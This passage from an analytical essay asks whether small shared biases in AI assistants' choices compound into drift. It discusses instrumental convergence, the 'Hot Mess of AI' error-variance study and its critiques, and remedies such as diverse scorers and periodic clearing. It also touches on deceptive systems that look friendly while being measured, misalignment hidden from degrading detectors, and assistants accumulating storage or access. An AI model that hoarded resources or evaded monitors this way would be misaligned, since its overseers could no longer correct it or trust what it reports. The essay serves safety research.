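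There is also evidence of real randomness. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 pairings of a model and a task in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain that difference. The successful runs had more in common. In 58% of tasks, different models succeeded with much the same set of tools. So if the tracked quantity is spending on one of those tools, competent choices will have a shared component even without any error.

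### Resources that serve many ends

Money, storage and access are useful for most purposes, so an assistant might keep them whatever goals its users have. AI-safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. It would be a particularly persistent source of drift, because varying the objectives wouldn't remove it.

The mathematics of retargetability gives one argument for expecting a maximizer to keep its options open. A chooser is retargetable if changing its objective can redirect it to different outcomes. For example, a game might offer one move that leads to a single final outcome and another that leads to a fork with two more. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. In four of them the best outcome lies beyond the fork, so a maximizer takes the fork for most objectives.

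According to the general theorem, if one set of outcomes contains n separate copies of another, then among all rearrangements of an objective, at least n times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The result also covers choosers that don't maximize, including those that minimize their objective, those that take the best of a few random options, and quantilizers, so mild optimization alone doesn't avoid the bias toward larger sets.

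However, the theorem compares the larger set with the smaller one, while z compares a selected series with an unselected one. Picking at random among the three outcomes also lands beyond the fork two-thirds of the time. Averaged over the six assignments, each of these choosers lands there equally often, so there is no shift relative to random picking.

If the default is a random first move, which reaches the fork half the time, then a maximizer that reaches it two-thirds of the time represents a real shift. If we count a move to the fork as +1 and the other move as −1, the maximizer's average step is 1/3, and the accumulated drift exceeds the standard deviation of the noise after eight choices.

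Choosing the better of two random plans produces no drift in this game. For any two plans with different outcomes, each is better under half of the assignments, so over all objectives the chance of reaching the fork stays at one half. Choosing the best of three raises it to 53%, and drift then overtakes noise after about 255 choices.

The storage example picks the better of two options, so this kind of counting can't produce its correlation of 0.02. The correlation would have to come from objectives that tend to favor spare storage. They might, since people seldom ask for a job to run out of room, but they might instead favor less spare storage if users or developers penalize waste. The theorem gives every rearrangement of an objective equal weight, but the objectives that come from people's requests and from training aren't spread that evenly.

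Evidence from actual models is limited. In an essay on whether repeated changes to an AI system add up to misalignment, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal say that they don't really see the kind of instrumental convergence that such counting arguments depend on. Most of the misaligned behaviour they had seen resembled characters in the training text or behaviour that training had rewarded. They add that these arguments may become more plausible for more powerful systems.

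### Are AI errors mostly noise?

If an assistant's errors vary randomly from run to run, they should add up slowly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of the error is random. They gave a fixed model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its average answer is correct but individual answers vary.

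The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about risky AI behaviour. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

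In every setting, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, or slightly less so. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

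A simple random walk predicts the opposite effect of length. With a constant bias and unrelated noise, the variance's share of the squared total after n steps is

1/(1 + n/n*)

which falls as n grows and reaches one half at the crossover. A rising share therefore suggests that no constant push was accumulating within these tasks. This is probably the best experimental evidence against a large shared component.

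The evidence doesn't extend easily to a long chain of separate tasks. The error in a multiple-choice answer is bounded, so drift can't keep growing. The study also measures bias separately for each question and doesn't test whether the biases on different questions are in the same direction. If they are, the accumulated error becomes mostly bias after 99 steps when each step's error is 99% variance, and after 999 steps when it is 99.9% variance.

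Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believe the training objective was not badly misspecified. They worry that bias from a badly misspecified objective would come to dominate as models improve. The flawed reward model is an example of such an objective.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the study's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would score as almost perfectly incoherent, and questions why that should reassure anyone. In a chain of additive choices, the square of the total bias would overtake the total variance after a billion choices if 0.000001 is the bias itself, or after a thousand if it is the squared bias, as in the formula.

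The critique also argues that the study overstates its case that larger models make less consistent errors, and that a deceptive system could look inconsistent but friendly while researchers measure it. A commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so the measure could treat skilled play as noise. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, which would be a property of the questions, not the models.

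Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, apologized for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post and revised it. He still calls the relationship with task length extremely robust. He argues that if variance dominates a model's errors, any wrong goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

Variance between reruns can't establish whether choices are consistent over time, because a factor may differ between runs and stay constant within each one, as with the two coins. Suppose the assistant must interpret a vague instruction to keep whatever it may need. In half the runs it reads this generously and in the other half strictly, and it keeps the same reading for all 100,000 tasks. Averaged over reruns, the storage total has no bias, so its error-incoherence is 1. Yet if the reading shifts each choice by about 0.11 GB, every run ends about 11,300 GB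 above or below the default.

One of the study's authors conceded the underlying point in the discussion of the first critique, proposing the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency" and saying that the study didn't examine whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. Measuring that correlation would be more useful for a long chain. In the storage example, the totals for the first and second halves of each run would have a correlation of about 0.86 across runs, compared with zero for independent noise.

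### What each remedy changes

The remedies act on different parts of z = r × i × √n, and they differ in their effects and drawbacks. The table applies each one to the storage example, where, without any remedy, the expected excess is 11,300 GB and z is 3.6.

| Remedy | What it changes | Typical excess | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a quarter of the tasks | n | 2,800 GB | 1.8 |
| Choose at random half the time | i | 5,600 GB | 1.8 |
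| Use 100 scorers with unrelated flaws | average r | 1,130 GB, up or down | 0.36 |
| Use 100 scorers whose flaws have a correlation of 0.3 | average r | 6,300 GB, up or down | 2.0 |
| Clear 0.1% of the excess before each choice | memory length | 113 GB | 0.5 |
| Correct most of the common flaw, so that r = 0.002 | r itself | 1,130 GB | 0.36 |

(The two rows with 100 scorers assume that each scorer's correlation with storage is 0.02 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.)

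Fewer tasks and milder choices reduce the benefit along with the drift. Choosing at random half the time halves the unwanted storage, but it also halves the gain in plan quality, so the ratio of unwanted storage to benefit stays the same.

As with a rotating pool of objectives, using different scorers helps only against flaws they don't share. More scorers wouldn't help if the preference for spare storage came from the tasks themselves.

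Averaging repeated answers from one model is also called ensembling, but it is a different remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. In a long chain, this would reduce the noise but not the drift, so the drift would overtake the noise sooner.

Regular clearing is the only remedy in the table that limits the excess no matter how many tasks follow. It requires a fixed baseline and reversible effects. An administrator can release reserved storage, for example, but nobody can unsend an email. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about correcting errors in the world.

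Clearing also depends on reliable measurement, and there is no meter for an AI system's values as there is for storage. Clymer and colleagues built a toy model in which training corrects a system whenever a detector reports misalignment. Each correction improves the system but also makes the detector slightly less reliable, so hidden misalignment can build up. When they added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero.

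Correction worked better in the simulation of 10,000 agents. Removing agents with detectable misalignment left a population that changed ever more slowly, and alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The absolute rate of decline depended heavily on how many slow-changing agents there were at the start. A small experiment with real language models was inconclusive. One model hardly changed under further training, while another became more misaligned and then less so.

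Correcting the common flaw sacrifices the least benefit, but someone has to find it first. By the 8n* rule, an auditor needs about 63,000 choices to detect the drift from total storage alone, or about 9,800 if they can also see the rejected plans. Showing after the correction that r is still 0.002 rather than zero would take a hundred times as many. It therefore makes sense to combine the correction with regular clearing. With r = 0.002 and a memory length of 1,000 choices, the expected excess is only about 11 GB, and z is 0.05.

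### Does compounding need a consistent objective?

The strongest argument that it does is the limit on z derived earlier. When the objectives' scores have an average correlation of zero, that limit is 0.56 for better-of-two choices, no matter how many tasks follow.

Large projects also depend on the order of decisions, not just their sum. Moving a company's files to a secret server takes particular steps in a particular order, and an assistant whose objective changes with each decision has no reason to take the next step. A commenter who defends the Hot Mess study argues that a system that picked a new goal at random each day would have to lose track of what it was doing the day before, and would probably accomplish little. On this view, the finding that errors are less consistent on longer tasks is good news.

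The opposing argument relies on the same limit. In the storage example, the objectives need an average score correlation of only about 0.0004 to allow a z of 3.6. Anyone comparing two of these objectives would see no common goal, and none of them needs to mention storage. A side effect that recurs in the same direction is enough to produce this correlation, and better models may reproduce that side effect more reliably.

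An AI system can also cause harm without pursuing a goal. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the blog post that preceded the study, suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Used-up storage, overspent budgets and forgotten access permissions can do damage even if they serve no one's purpose.

The two arguments are compatible once we specify the harm. A tiny average correlation is enough to build up a quantity that accumulates, even if the objectives differ in almost every other way. But the sum is little guide to a result that depends on many steps fitting together, because something has to coordinate those steps. The accumulated resources can still matter in that case, since a later system with a consistent objective could start with 11,300 GB of storage that no one remembers granting.
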